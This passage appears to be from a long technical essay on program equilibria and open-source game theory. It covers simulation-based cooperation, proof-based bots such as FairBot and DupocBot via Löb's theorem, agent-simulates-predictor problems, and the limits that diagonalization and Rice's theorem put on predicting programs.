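With three players, the natural extension of Grounded cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise runs both opponents, cooperating only if both do. Each run that doesn't end at once starts two more, so each run starts 2(1 − e) new runs on average. The expected total is finite only if this average is below 1, which requires e to be greater than 1/2. In the two-player game above, an e of more than 1/3 already made some defection worthwhile.

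Below 1/2, the program may never finish. Let h be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if it cooperates outright, or if it runs both opponents and both of those runs finish:

h = e + (1 − e)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = e/(1 − e). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, shows that the probability of finishing can't exceed e/(1 − e) when e is below 1/2. If e is 0.1, the program finishes only one time in nine.

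Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can either give every player 1, including themselves, or keep 2. Each program cooperates outright with probability e, and otherwise simulates a random opponent and copies its move. If one player instead defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − e)/(1 + e). The defector gains q on average from its own defections and loses 2q(1 − e)/(1 + e) from the others', so cooperation is stable for e up to 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because any defection lowers the payoff of every other player.

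This method fails when players have to punish the right player. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 each either cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave the others alone or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If nobody defects, all three get 6. A lone defector gets 11. If player 2 defects, player 3 can respond by defecting and player 1 by taking 3 from player 2. Either response alone leaves player 2 with 8, still more than 6, but both together leave it with 5.

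Now suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or it may be responding to a defection by player 3 that it saw in its own simulation. Player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

### Fixing the depth in advance

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program determine how deep its simulations will go before it starts any. They first suppose that all the programs can read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below e. If e is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the count is 2.

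A program whose count is 0 moves immediately. Any other program runs all the players' programs, including its own, on shortened lists. In this example, it runs them on the list starting at 0.04, where the count is 0, and on the list starting at 0.35, where the count is 1. Every simulated program has a lower count than the program running it, so the process has to end.

The results resemble the record of a repeated game. The moves at count 0 are the first round, the moves at count 1 are the second, and the real programs move in the third. Each program can therefore check who defected first. A simulated program can't determine how many rounds will follow its own, so it can't defect only in the real one.

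The number of runs would still grow exponentially with the count if a program repeated simulations it had already run. With three players and a count of 10, one program would set off 4¹⁰ runs, or more than a million, but only 30 of them are different. A program that stores and reuses its results avoids the repetition, and its expected running time is then finite.

A player might still try to hide a defection by using private random numbers, which would differ between the simulation and the real game. The program therefore checks whether a simulated opponent has read its own private numbers, and the other players can punish an opponent that has. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that take these precautions. The programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their moves, provided each player gets strictly more than the payoff the others could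 hold them to.

### When the random numbers are not shared

If each program has its own list, their counts differ, and one player may detect a defection that another misses. Cooper and colleagues show the consequences with a game about three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

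When pirate 1 defects, the other two can limit its payoff to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer at the same time. Pirate 1 can exploit this by defecting whenever a certain number further down its list is below 0.75. All the copies of pirate 1 that pirate 2 simulates see the same number, so they all defect or all cooperate, and pirate 2 learns nothing from running more of them. Pirates 2 and 3 therefore each detect a defection at most 75% of the time, independently of each other. Pirate 1 averages at least 10.75 if they punish it by hiring lawyers and at least 10.66 if they punish it by defecting, which is more than it would get by cooperating.

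A cleverer simulation would not help. Cooper and colleagues consider every program that uses its opponents' code only by running it and always halts against opponents that halt. Each program has a random depth, and a pirate who defects only at or beyond a certain depth can be detected only by programs that reach a greater depth. If pirate 1 defects from the greatest depth it reaches at least 75% of the time, pirate 2 must reach at least one step deeper 75% of the time to deter it. But then pirate 2 could defect at that greater depth, and pirate 1 would have to go deeper again 75% of the time. This is impossible, because the first depth was the greatest that pirate 1 reaches that often.

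But three copies of a text-matching program could sustain the equal split without shared random numbers, because each would always detect a changed text. Text-matching programs, though fragile, can therefore reach outcomes that the robust programs can't.

Independent lists do less harm when punishments add up. In the game where player 1 can take 3 from a defector, a player who defects with probability q gains 5q on average. Each of the other two players detects this with probability at least q(1 − e) and then takes 3 from the defector, whether or not the other does too. The defector therefore loses at least 6q(1 − e) on average, which is more than the gain if e is below 1/6.

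Running the opponent more than once can also help. Suppose that player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program once as a test and sends the money only if the test returns the $4. If player 2's program returns the $4 with probability f each time it runs, its expected payoff is f(6 − 4f), which is highest at f = 3/4. Player 2 then keeps all the money it receives a quarter of the time and averages $2.25.

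If player 1 instead runs player 2's program twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and sends the money only if both runs return it, player 2's expected payoff becomes f²(6 − 4f). This rises with f until f = 1, where player 2 gets $2. Player 2 then does best by always returning the money, and a one-line program that does so can't lead to an endless regress.

### An agent that can run its predictor

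All of these programs need enough time to run their opponents. In Howard's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the fast program could do this, while the slow one could only reason about its opponent. Both still got a payoff of 3, so being able to simulate its opponent did not hurt the fast program.

Running another agent's code can be harmful in Newcomb's problem when the agent has far more computing power than its predictor. Gary Drescher pointed out this case, which LessWrong contributors call "agent simulates predictor". The agent runs the predictor, writes the result into the world program as a fixed value, and two-boxes. The predictor foresees this without running the agent, so the agent gets $1,000, while an agent whose whole program is `return "one-box"` gets $1,000,000.

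The story is consistent. The prediction is correct, and the agent knows what the opaque box holds. If the agent makes a mistake, it is writing the prediction in as a fixed value. The search over policies recommended one-boxing because the same policy appeared in both the line for the prediction and the line for the choice. Here the predictor reasons about the policy without calling it, and once the agent has the prediction, the line for the prediction contains only a fixed value.

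The problem is hard to dismiss as rigged. It is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since the predictor fills the box for any agent it can foresee taking one box.

In one formal version, both programs search for proofs, and the result depends on their axioms as well as their speed. The agent one-boxes if its axioms are strong enough to show that the predictor's proofs are reliable. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has the more powerful search, the agent two-boxes and finds the box empty.

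### Dividing ten dollars

The same weakness appears in a game that *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes from a paper by Soares and Fallenstein, who credit it to Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

One player is a human, and the other is an agent that follows UDT and can simulate her perfectly. The human doesn't know how UDT works in detail, but she knows that the agent predicts well, so she reasons that if she writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1. She writes 9, and the agent, having predicted this, writes 1 because anything higher would leave it with nothing. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the better predictor.

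Writing the greedy number can be the better choice even if the opponent's prediction is imperfect. The post considers a smaller version of the game in which the numbers may add up to at most 3. If the players choose between 1 and 2, writing 1 earns $1 for certain. Writing 2 earns $2 if the opponent predicts it and writes 1, and nothing if the opponent writes 2. If the opponent predicts correctly with probability P, writing 2 earns $2P on average, which is more than $1 whenever P is above 1/2.

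Readers of the post compared the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. One reader said that if you play Chicken with God, God loses, because he knows whether you will swerve. Another said that a rock on the accelerator would also beat any intelligent driver. Someone objected that a rock has no preferences and so can't win anything, but the point still holds if the rock is replaced with a driver who reacts too slowly to swerve.

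Another commenter explained the human's advantage as a kind of commitment. The agent can predict that she won't write a low number, so it has no reason to ask for more. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes a similar asymmetry when only one side's code is open. Game theorists analyse this as a Stackelberg game, in which the open side moves first and the other side replies. Moving first is valuable when two players divide a fixed sum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, an open program that cooperates with a copying opponent leaves both players better off than mutual defection would.

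One reader objected that the human must be a perfect predictor too, since she correctly predicts that the agent will write 1. Others replied that she couldn't predict an arbitrary opponent. She infers the agent's move from one general fact about it, whereas the agent learns her move by simulating her. The weak predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same kind of knowledge as the human. It can't run the agent, but it knows that the agent will treat the prediction as fixed.

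### Choosing before calculating

The usual remedy applies Dai's policy selection to calculations as well as observations. The agent treats the prediction as an input it hasn't yet received and decides in advance how to respond to each possible value. In Newcomb's problem, this gives it four policies.

| If the prediction is "one-box" | If the prediction is "two-box" | Correct prediction | Payoff |
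|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | "one-box" | $1,000,000 |
| two-box | two-box | "two-box" | $1,000 |
| one-box | two-box | either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| two-box | one-box | none | depends on the predictor's error |

The policy in the first row is the only one that guarantees $1,000,000 from a correct predictor. An agent that keeps to this policy can run the predictor without harm, because the result doesn't affect what it does. Under the last policy, the agent does the opposite of whatever it computes. The proof that no general test for halting exists uses the same trick.

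LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists Abram Demski's post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The word "most" is justified because the agent has to calculate enough to discover that its predictor is reliable, but must choose its policy before it discovers the prediction. If the predictor takes a million steps, the agent could safely stop and choose after a thousand, but a thousand may be too many if the predictor takes only a hundred. The agent could also learn the prediction indirectly, for instance by proving a theorem that implies it. Counting steps alone therefore can't determine when the agent should choose, and Dai's verdict that the problem is unsolved still applies to the general case.

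The predictor must also be able to foresee the policy the agent chooses. If the agent needs a billion steps to settle on one-boxing, a predictor that can run only a million steps may never find out. An agent that wants the million dollars must therefore keep this part of its reasoning short and easy to follow, even if it is capable of much more elaborate reasoning.

Information about other programs is often useful, which counts against the simpler suggestion that the agent should never run the predictor. For example, if a fixed program fills the opaque box regardless of the agent's policy, one-boxing costs $1,000. To know when to avoid the information, the agent needs to know whether the other program's output depends on its policy, and finding that out may require running or analysing the program.

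In the ten-dollar game, choosing a policy first gives the agent bargaining power. Its policy could be to write 5 if it predicts that the human will write 5 or less, and 10 otherwise. A human who understands this policy will write 5, because any larger number gets her nothing. The agent then gets $5 instead of $1.

The same policy earns the agent nothing against an opponent that writes 9 regardless of the agent's policy. If a share r of its opponents would adjust to the policy and the rest always write 9, refusing earns an average of 5r dollars, while giving in earns $1, so refusing is better if r is above 1/5. The agent has to estimate r before it simulates its opponent, because once it knows that the opponent writes 9, writing 10 will look like giving up $1.

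A reader of the post suggested that the agent would do even better by turning itself into a program that always writes 9. That works only against an opponent who learns of the change and adjusts. If the opponent has already settled on 9 by the same reasoning, the numbers add up to 18 and both players get nothing.

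## Proving what another agent's code will do

Two programs that predict each other by simulation need some way to end the chain of runs, such as sometimes cooperating without running a simulation. A program can also predict its opponent without running it, by searching for a proof about what the opponent's code returns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that do this don't get stuck, even though each has to prove something about what the other proves. Whether they cooperate depends on what they try to prove.

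### A program that cooperates on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it.

```
FairBot:   if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = cooperate":  return "cooperate"
           otherwise:                                     return "defect"
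```

PA is Peano arithmetic, the formal system that Slepnev's agents used to reason about their own code. The search has no length limit, so no computer could run FairBot as written, but this makes FairBot easier to analyse.

If the opponent always cooperates, there is a short proof that it does, so FairBot cooperates. If the opponent always defects, PA doesn't prove that it cooperates, assuming that PA proves only truths, so FairBot defects. In general, FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent does too, so it never gets the payoff of 0. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

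When FairBot plays another FairBot, each finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This result is not obvious, because it also seems consistent for neither to find a proof and both to defect. Slepnev ruled out that second outcome in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission.

### Five lines to mutual cooperation

Suppose that two players wrote their FairBots separately, so the texts differ. Let A be the statement "the first program cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second program cooperates with the first". As before, □P means "PA can prove P". PA proves each of these lines:

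1. □B → A, and □A → B. Each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does. PA can establish this from the two texts.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1, with ∧ standing for "and".
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both programs cooperate also yields a proof about each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem, under which PA proves any P for which it proves □P → P.

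Since PA proves A and proves B, each program's search succeeds and both programs cooperate.

Line 1 covers only what the second program does if some proof of A exists, whatever that proof looks like, so the first program doesn't have to retrace the second's search. People who expect the search to fail usually imagine that the first program would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. The self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem, here "if PA can prove this sentence, both programs cooperate", replaces this endless series.

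*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* describes an informal counterpart. Two institutions each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. They inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction is circular, but it comes true without any penalty for not cooperating, because each institution can read it, conclude that the other will cooperate, and then cooperate under its own policy. The paper conjectures that Löb's theorem has a simple proof that follows the same pattern.

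Line 4 has no counterpart for defection, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default. Suppose PA proved that both FairBots defect. To conclude that they really do defect, PA would also have to rule out a proof that they cooperate, since that proof would make them cooperate. Ruling it out amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do.

Löb's theorem also led an agent to take $5 instead of $10. That agent acted on a conditional about an act it didn't take, which was true only because it didn't take that act. FairBot acts on a statement about what its opponent actually does, so a valid proof can't mislead it as long as PA is sound.

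### Other axioms and a stricter program

FairBot doesn't compare texts, so spacing, wording and even the programming language make no difference. The two programs can also use different axioms, as long as some common system can carry out the five-line argument and each program's system proves everything the common one does. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two systems can even contradict each other. If one FairBot searched for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, they would still cooperate.

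Other opponents can exploit the second of these FairBots, though, because its extra axiom is false. An opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 always defects, but the false axiom implies that it cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0. Mutual cooperation is still possible with a false axiom, but protection from exploitation requires a proof system that proves only truths.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things:

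- in PA, that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes the test, and so does another PrudentBot. The second test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against a defector only when PA has no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists.

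### Proofs with a length limit

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch (2016, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* applies it to two programs that each search for proofs of up to k characters.

```
DupocBot(k):  search proofs of up to k characters that
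                  opponent(DupocBot(k)) = "cooperate"
              if one exists:  return "cooperate"
              otherwise:      return "defect"

CupodBot(k):  search proofs of up to k characters that
                  opponent(CupodBot(k)) = "defect"
              if one exists:  return "defect"
              otherwise:      return "cooperate"
```

The names stand for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and "cooperate unless proof of defection". DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on proof length. Only finitely many texts have at most k characters, so both programs always halt.

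The limit k on proof length can change the result even against a very simple opponent. If k is 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that. If k is a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

A limit on proof length seems to make the regress worse. If DupocBot had to reproduce its opponent's proof inside its own, and the opponent had to do the same, no proof could fit within k characters. In talks to a total of about 100 computer science students and faculty, audiences were asked what two DupocBots would do against each other. After about five minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and the program would defect.

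They were wrong for large k. Let P(k) be a statement that mentions k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself". Suppose a system proves that, for every k above some number, P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. By Critch's theorem, P(k) then has a proof of at most k characters once k is large enough. The condition holds for DupocBot because it cooperates exactly when it finds such a proof.

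The proof fits within the limit because it covers all large values of k at once. Its general part has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k mostly adds k's digits. Raising k from a million to a billion lets the program search proofs a thousand times longer, but adds only three digits wherever the proof mentions k. The proof doesn't have to trace the other program's search step by step.

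The theorem also applies to CupodBot. A proof that CupodBot defects against itself would make it defect, so for large k such a proof exists and both copies defect. Two CupodBots therefore get 1 each, while two DupocBots get 3 each, even though CupodBot seems kinder because it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator. If k were 10, neither program would find a proof, so two CupodBots would cooperate and get 3 each, and two DupocBots would defect and get 1 each.

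Two DupocBots also form a program equilibrium, because a player who switches programs can't earn more than 3 from an unexploitable opponent. An opponent can exploit CupodBot by defecting with code so complicated that proving the defection takes more than k characters. CupodBot then cooperates, and the opponent gets 5.

The theorem extends to programs that randomize. In one variant, the program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, that is at least 80%, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

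### Swapping cooperation and defection

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* conjectured, but did not prove, that when a DupocBot plays a CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Symmetry alone doesn't prove this, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" seems to turn one program into the other but leaves the proof checker unchanged. Proofs about one move might happen to be shorter in that checker than proofs about the other.

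*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* removes this obstacle by using a specific proof system. The system adds to PA two symbols for the moves and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. It also includes a second version of this axiom with the symbols exchanged. A proof's length is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two move symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

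The system also has to refer to programs, which it does with numerical codes. An ordinary code number wouldn't change when the move symbols are exchanged, so the paper builds the names of programs in such a way that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Exchange the moves everywhere in a match between DupocBot and CupodBot. DupocBot becomes CupodBot and CupodBot becomes DupocBot, so this is the same match with the players in reverse order.
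2. Each search succeeds after the exchange exactly when it succeeded before, because the proofs have the same lengths. So each program's move after the exchange is the opposite of the original move.
3. CupodBot's move is therefore the opposite of DupocBot's, which leaves only two possible results.
4. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does too.

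DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k. The table gives each program's payoff against four opponents when k is large.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the two programs meet, DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within the limit, so both searches fail.

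The result settles the conjecture for this proof system. In a system that defines "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0, proofs about the two moves could differ in length, and the second step might fail.

### A conditional that makes itself true

Both papers also study programs that try to prove if-then statements about their own moves. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For large k, it cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* included an easy exercise asking what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates, and gave the answer that DIMCID cooperates.

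*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that this answer is wrong for large k. Suppose "DIMCID defects" has a short proof. The conditional "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" then has a false antecedent, so a few more lines prove it. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make the statement true, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so for any opponent, DIMCID defects once k is large enough.

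CIMCIC escapes this trap because a proof that it defects would also establish the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates." CIMCIC would then cooperate, contradicting the proof, so a sound system can't contain a short proof that CIMCIC defects. This resembles the chicken rule, which makes an agent perform any act that it proves it won't perform. DIMCID lacks this protection, because a proof that it won't cooperate gives it a reason not to.

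### What the machine checked

The authors also checked their results in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a formal proof. The Lean code has about 159,000 lines and contains 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but the authors supplied the definitions and the statements to prove. Readers don't have to trust the models, because Lean rejects invalid proofs whoever wrote them. But Lean doesn't check whether the definitions describe the intended programs and proof system, so readers still have to examine the definitions. The paper lists ten that everything else depends on.

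More than half of the code is about one assumption behind the bounded theorem. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* had assumed that if a statement has a proof of length n, the system can prove that such a proof exists, using a second proof whose length is proportional to n. The newer paper proves a weaker bound for its own system, in which the length of the second proof can grow as roughly the 16th power of n. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

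Twelve programs form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. The Lean code settles 69 of them. In the other nine, the result depends on whether a program can give a short proof that another program's search fails. A proof that checked every text of up to k characters would itself be far longer than k characters.

One program paired with DupocBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it recognises by its text. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if the search fails. The search fails against DupocBot, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of at most k characters finds nothing.

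A failed proof search doesn't always have a short proof that it failed. Consider a program that searches for a proof, of length at most k, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false, so it defects. A proof that the search failed could be extended slightly into a proof that the program defects, and that proof must be longer than k, or the search would have found it. A program may therefore need a limit higher than k to prove that a search with limit k failed. How much higher is connected to an open problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a system has no contradiction of up to a given length.

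This matters for PrudentBot, whose second test is about a failed search. The version without limits cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot. The paper builds a version that uses the same limit k for both tests. Two copies of this version cooperate if short proofs of failure are available, and otherwise both defect. The same is true when it plays DupocBot. Barasz and colleagues had said that their theorems would hold for bounded programs with the right parameters, and the choice of parameters evidently matters.

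DupocBot does well among a larger set of programs, despite the undecided cases. The paper also considers players who choose among eight programs, possibly at random. In every equilibrium where both players always cooperate, each submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. In simulations where successful programs become more common, every starting population reached full cooperation. These results assume that the undecided cases have no short proofs of failure. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the starting populations reached full cooperation.

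### Proof compared with simulation

DupocBot and Grounded, Oesterheld's simulating program, both cooperate with reworded copies of themselves. They differ in what they can determine about an opponent and in the resources they need to do so.

Simulation requires a way to run the opponent's code to the end, and Grounded also needs random numbers to stop the chain of runs. Grounded doesn't have to analyze the code. DupocBot can be deterministic, but it needs the opponent's source code and enough rules about the programming language to prove what that code will do. If the code is too complicated for a short proof, DupocBot defects, even against an opponent that always cooperates. Grounded would run that opponent and copy its move.

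Proof protects better against defectors. Grounded averages 1 − e against a program that always defects, while DupocBot gets 1. DupocBot is also safe from opponents that can recognise a simulation, because it looks for a proof about their move in the real game and never runs them.

The usual objection to proof is that it takes too much computation. The sample code in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* tries texts in alphabetical order, using 100 characters. There are 10²⁰ texts of ten characters, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. Grounded averages only 100 runs at e = 0.01.

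But the order of the search doesn't affect the theorem. If both programs first check the known proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. That helps only when someone has already found the proof for that pair of programs. A program facing unfamiliar opponents needs a good search method, and the paper left open whether two DupocBots with such a method could finish on an ordinary computer. The Lean work doesn't settle this, because it proves what the programs would do but doesn't run their searches.

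### Programs of both kinds

In the 2022 note that showed Grounded cooperating with proof-based programs, Oesterheld deals with DupocBot in three steps:

1. If PA proves that Grounded cooperates, DupocBot cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does Grounded, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move.
3. So if PA proves that Grounded cooperates, Grounded does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it, and both programs cooperate.

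CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem to cooperate with Grounded, because the second step, with CIMCIC in place of DupocBot, is already the conditional that CIMCIC looks for.

PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against a program that always defects, but Grounded sometimes cooperates with such a program. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the requirement so that the opponent need only provably defect in that match with probability at least θ. PrudentBot then cooperates with Grounded if θ is no more than 1 − e. If e = 0.1, for example, PrudentBot cooperates when θ is 0.9. When θ is 0.95, it defects, and Grounded cooperates only a tenth of the time.

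With these settings, any two of the four programs cooperate, and every pair is an equilibrium for the payoffs in the note.

The note ignores limits on proof length for simplicity. This probably matters little for the argument about DupocBot, which has the form that Critch's bounded theorem requires. It matters more for PrudentBot, whose bounded version might not cooperate even with a copy of itself. The amount of computation is also a problem, because Grounded has to run DupocBot, including its whole proof search, to copy its move.

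### Neither program moves first

A simulated run has to finish before another run can copy it, but two DupocBots can run in any order. Each one's move depends on whether a certain statement about the other has a short enough proof, and that doesn't depend on when either program runs. Both would cooperate even if one finished a year before the other started, and neither run has any effect on the other.

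Even so, no opponent can defect against DupocBot and have it cooperate. The dominance argument for defection assumes that this is possible, since it holds DupocBot's cooperation fixed and compares a payoff of 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating. CDT can handle this when a player is choosing which program to submit. It is harder to say whether a program's move, once its text is fixed, influences the other program's move.

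Barasz and colleagues chose provability logic partly to reason about questions such as "what would they do if I did this". Their theorem about FairBot doesn't answer such a question, because FairBot never checks what would happen if it defected. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates and cooperates if it finds one, and Löb's theorem shows that this proof exists when the opponent is also FairBot. DIMCID does check what follows from its own cooperation, but PA's conditionals lead it to defect even against a program that cooperates with everyone. A program can reliably use proofs to determine what its opponent does, but not what the opponent would have done if the program had moved differently.

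The connection between the two moves also differs from the one between an agent and a predictor that runs its code. The agent and predictor agree because they compute the same function, while DupocBot and CupodBot make opposite moves even though their moves are connected. CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot defects because it responds only to what it can prove about CupodBot's move in k characters. To get DupocBot's cooperation, a program has to cooperate in a way that is easy to prove.

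## What source code leaves undetermined

DupocBot defects whenever it fails to prove that its opponent cooperates, even if the opponent always does. A longer proof search would correct this for many opponents, but no amount of searching would let one program correctly predict all others. Even a reader who knows exactly what the source code computes may not know what the agent will do, because the code doesn't contain the agent's inputs, its memory or the machine that runs it.

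### A program that contradicts its predictor

Suppose that a predictor is a program that takes an agent's source code and returns a forecast. Anyone who has the predictor's text can write this agent:

```
Contrary:  if predictor(Contrary) is "one-box":  return "two-box"
           otherwise:                            return "one-box"
```

Suppose an agent called Contrary contains a predictor as a subroutine and runs it on Contrary's own source code. If the predictor returns a forecast, Contrary does the opposite, so the forecast is wrong. If the predictor never finishes, it gives no forecast and Contrary never finishes either. One can write such an agent for any predictor, so no predictor correctly forecasts every program that can run it. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after a proof by Georg Cantor about infinite sets.

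Random numbers don't help the predictor much. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p and draws fresh random numbers on each run. Contrary runs the predictor and does the opposite of the forecast it gets, so the real forecast is right only when the two runs disagree. They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

Reliable prediction is still possible in Newcomb's problem, because Contrary needs the predictor's source code and enough time to run it, and the agent in the usual story has neither. Two programs can also predict each other, as two DupocBots do, provided that neither is written to make the other's forecast false.

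An unpredictable agent doesn't always earn more. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for a million steps and forecasts two-boxing if it has no answer by then. Contrary runs this predictor and does the opposite of its forecast. The predictor in turn runs Contrary, which runs the predictor again, and so on until the first million steps are up. The forecast is then two-boxing. Contrary proves it wrong by taking only the opaque box, but the box is empty, so Contrary earns $0, the worst payoff in the problem. If the predictor forecast one-boxing by default, Contrary would take both boxes and earn $1,001,000.

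*Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025), a LessWrong post, connects the argument with paranoia. It follows up a claim that people who may be facing deception have three sensible strategies: blinding themselves, eliminating the sources of deception and acting unpredictably. Contrary is an extreme case of acting unpredictably.

### Halting and Rice's theorem

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Alan Turing showed this in 1936, and the usual proof uses a variant of Contrary that does the opposite of what the supposed halting test predicts.

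Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to the functions that programs compute. For any property of those functions that some programs have and others lack, such as "returns 'cooperate' against a program that always defects", no program can decide correctly for every source code whether it has the property.

The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. To find out whether a program Q halts, one writes a new program that first runs Q, ignores the result and then cooperates. The new program cooperates if Q halts and returns nothing if it doesn't. A perfect test for cooperation would therefore reveal whether Q halts, which no test can do for every Q. For other properties, the new program imitates some program that has the property after running Q. (This assumes that a program that never halts lacks the property. If it has the property,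 one tests for the property's absence.)

Both theorems rule out a single test that handles every program, but they allow correct verdicts on particular programs. For example, a program that consists only of `return "one-box"` clearly one-boxes. A test can also answer "don't know" in hard cases and be right whenever it gives a verdict.

Restricting the language also helps. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program in it halts, and you can learn what a program does on a given input by running it. The tester generally has to be written in a richer language, because if it could be written in the restricted one, so could Contrary.

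Time limits have a similar effect. To find out whether a program halts within a million steps, we can run it for that many steps. Contrary can't make this test wrong. Running the test takes Contrary more than a million steps, so "no" is the right answer.

Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could test whether a program halts by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier memory state, which would mean it never halts. This is rarely practical, because even 300 bits of memory have more than 10⁹⁰ possible states.

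Programs have had trouble analysing one another even without an opponent like Contrary. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

### What the text leaves out

A program's source code fixes its policy, but its action also depends on its input. For example, a program might cooperate before 1 January and defect from then on. Anyone who reads the code can see this rule, but to predict what the program will do, they also have to know when it will run and whether its clock is right.

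Many programs also keep data between runs. Tit for tat, for example, repeats its opponent's last move, which it stores outside its source code. Two copies with different records may therefore make different moves. For a program that learns from experience, the stored data may determine nearly everything it does.

A reader who knows everything about a program except its random numbers still can't always predict its move. If the program cooperates with probability 0.7, the reader's predictions will be right at most 70% of the time on average. Many programs use a deterministic formula to produce numbers that only look random. A reader who learns the formula's starting value can predict them all, but that value is often stored outside the code. A hardware fault, such as a flipped bit, can also make the machine do something other than what the code specifies.

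The agent may also be running a different program from the one it shows. Program games exclude this by assuming that the submitted texts are the ones that run. Outside such a game, a player could show everyone the text-matching program Match but run a program that always defects.

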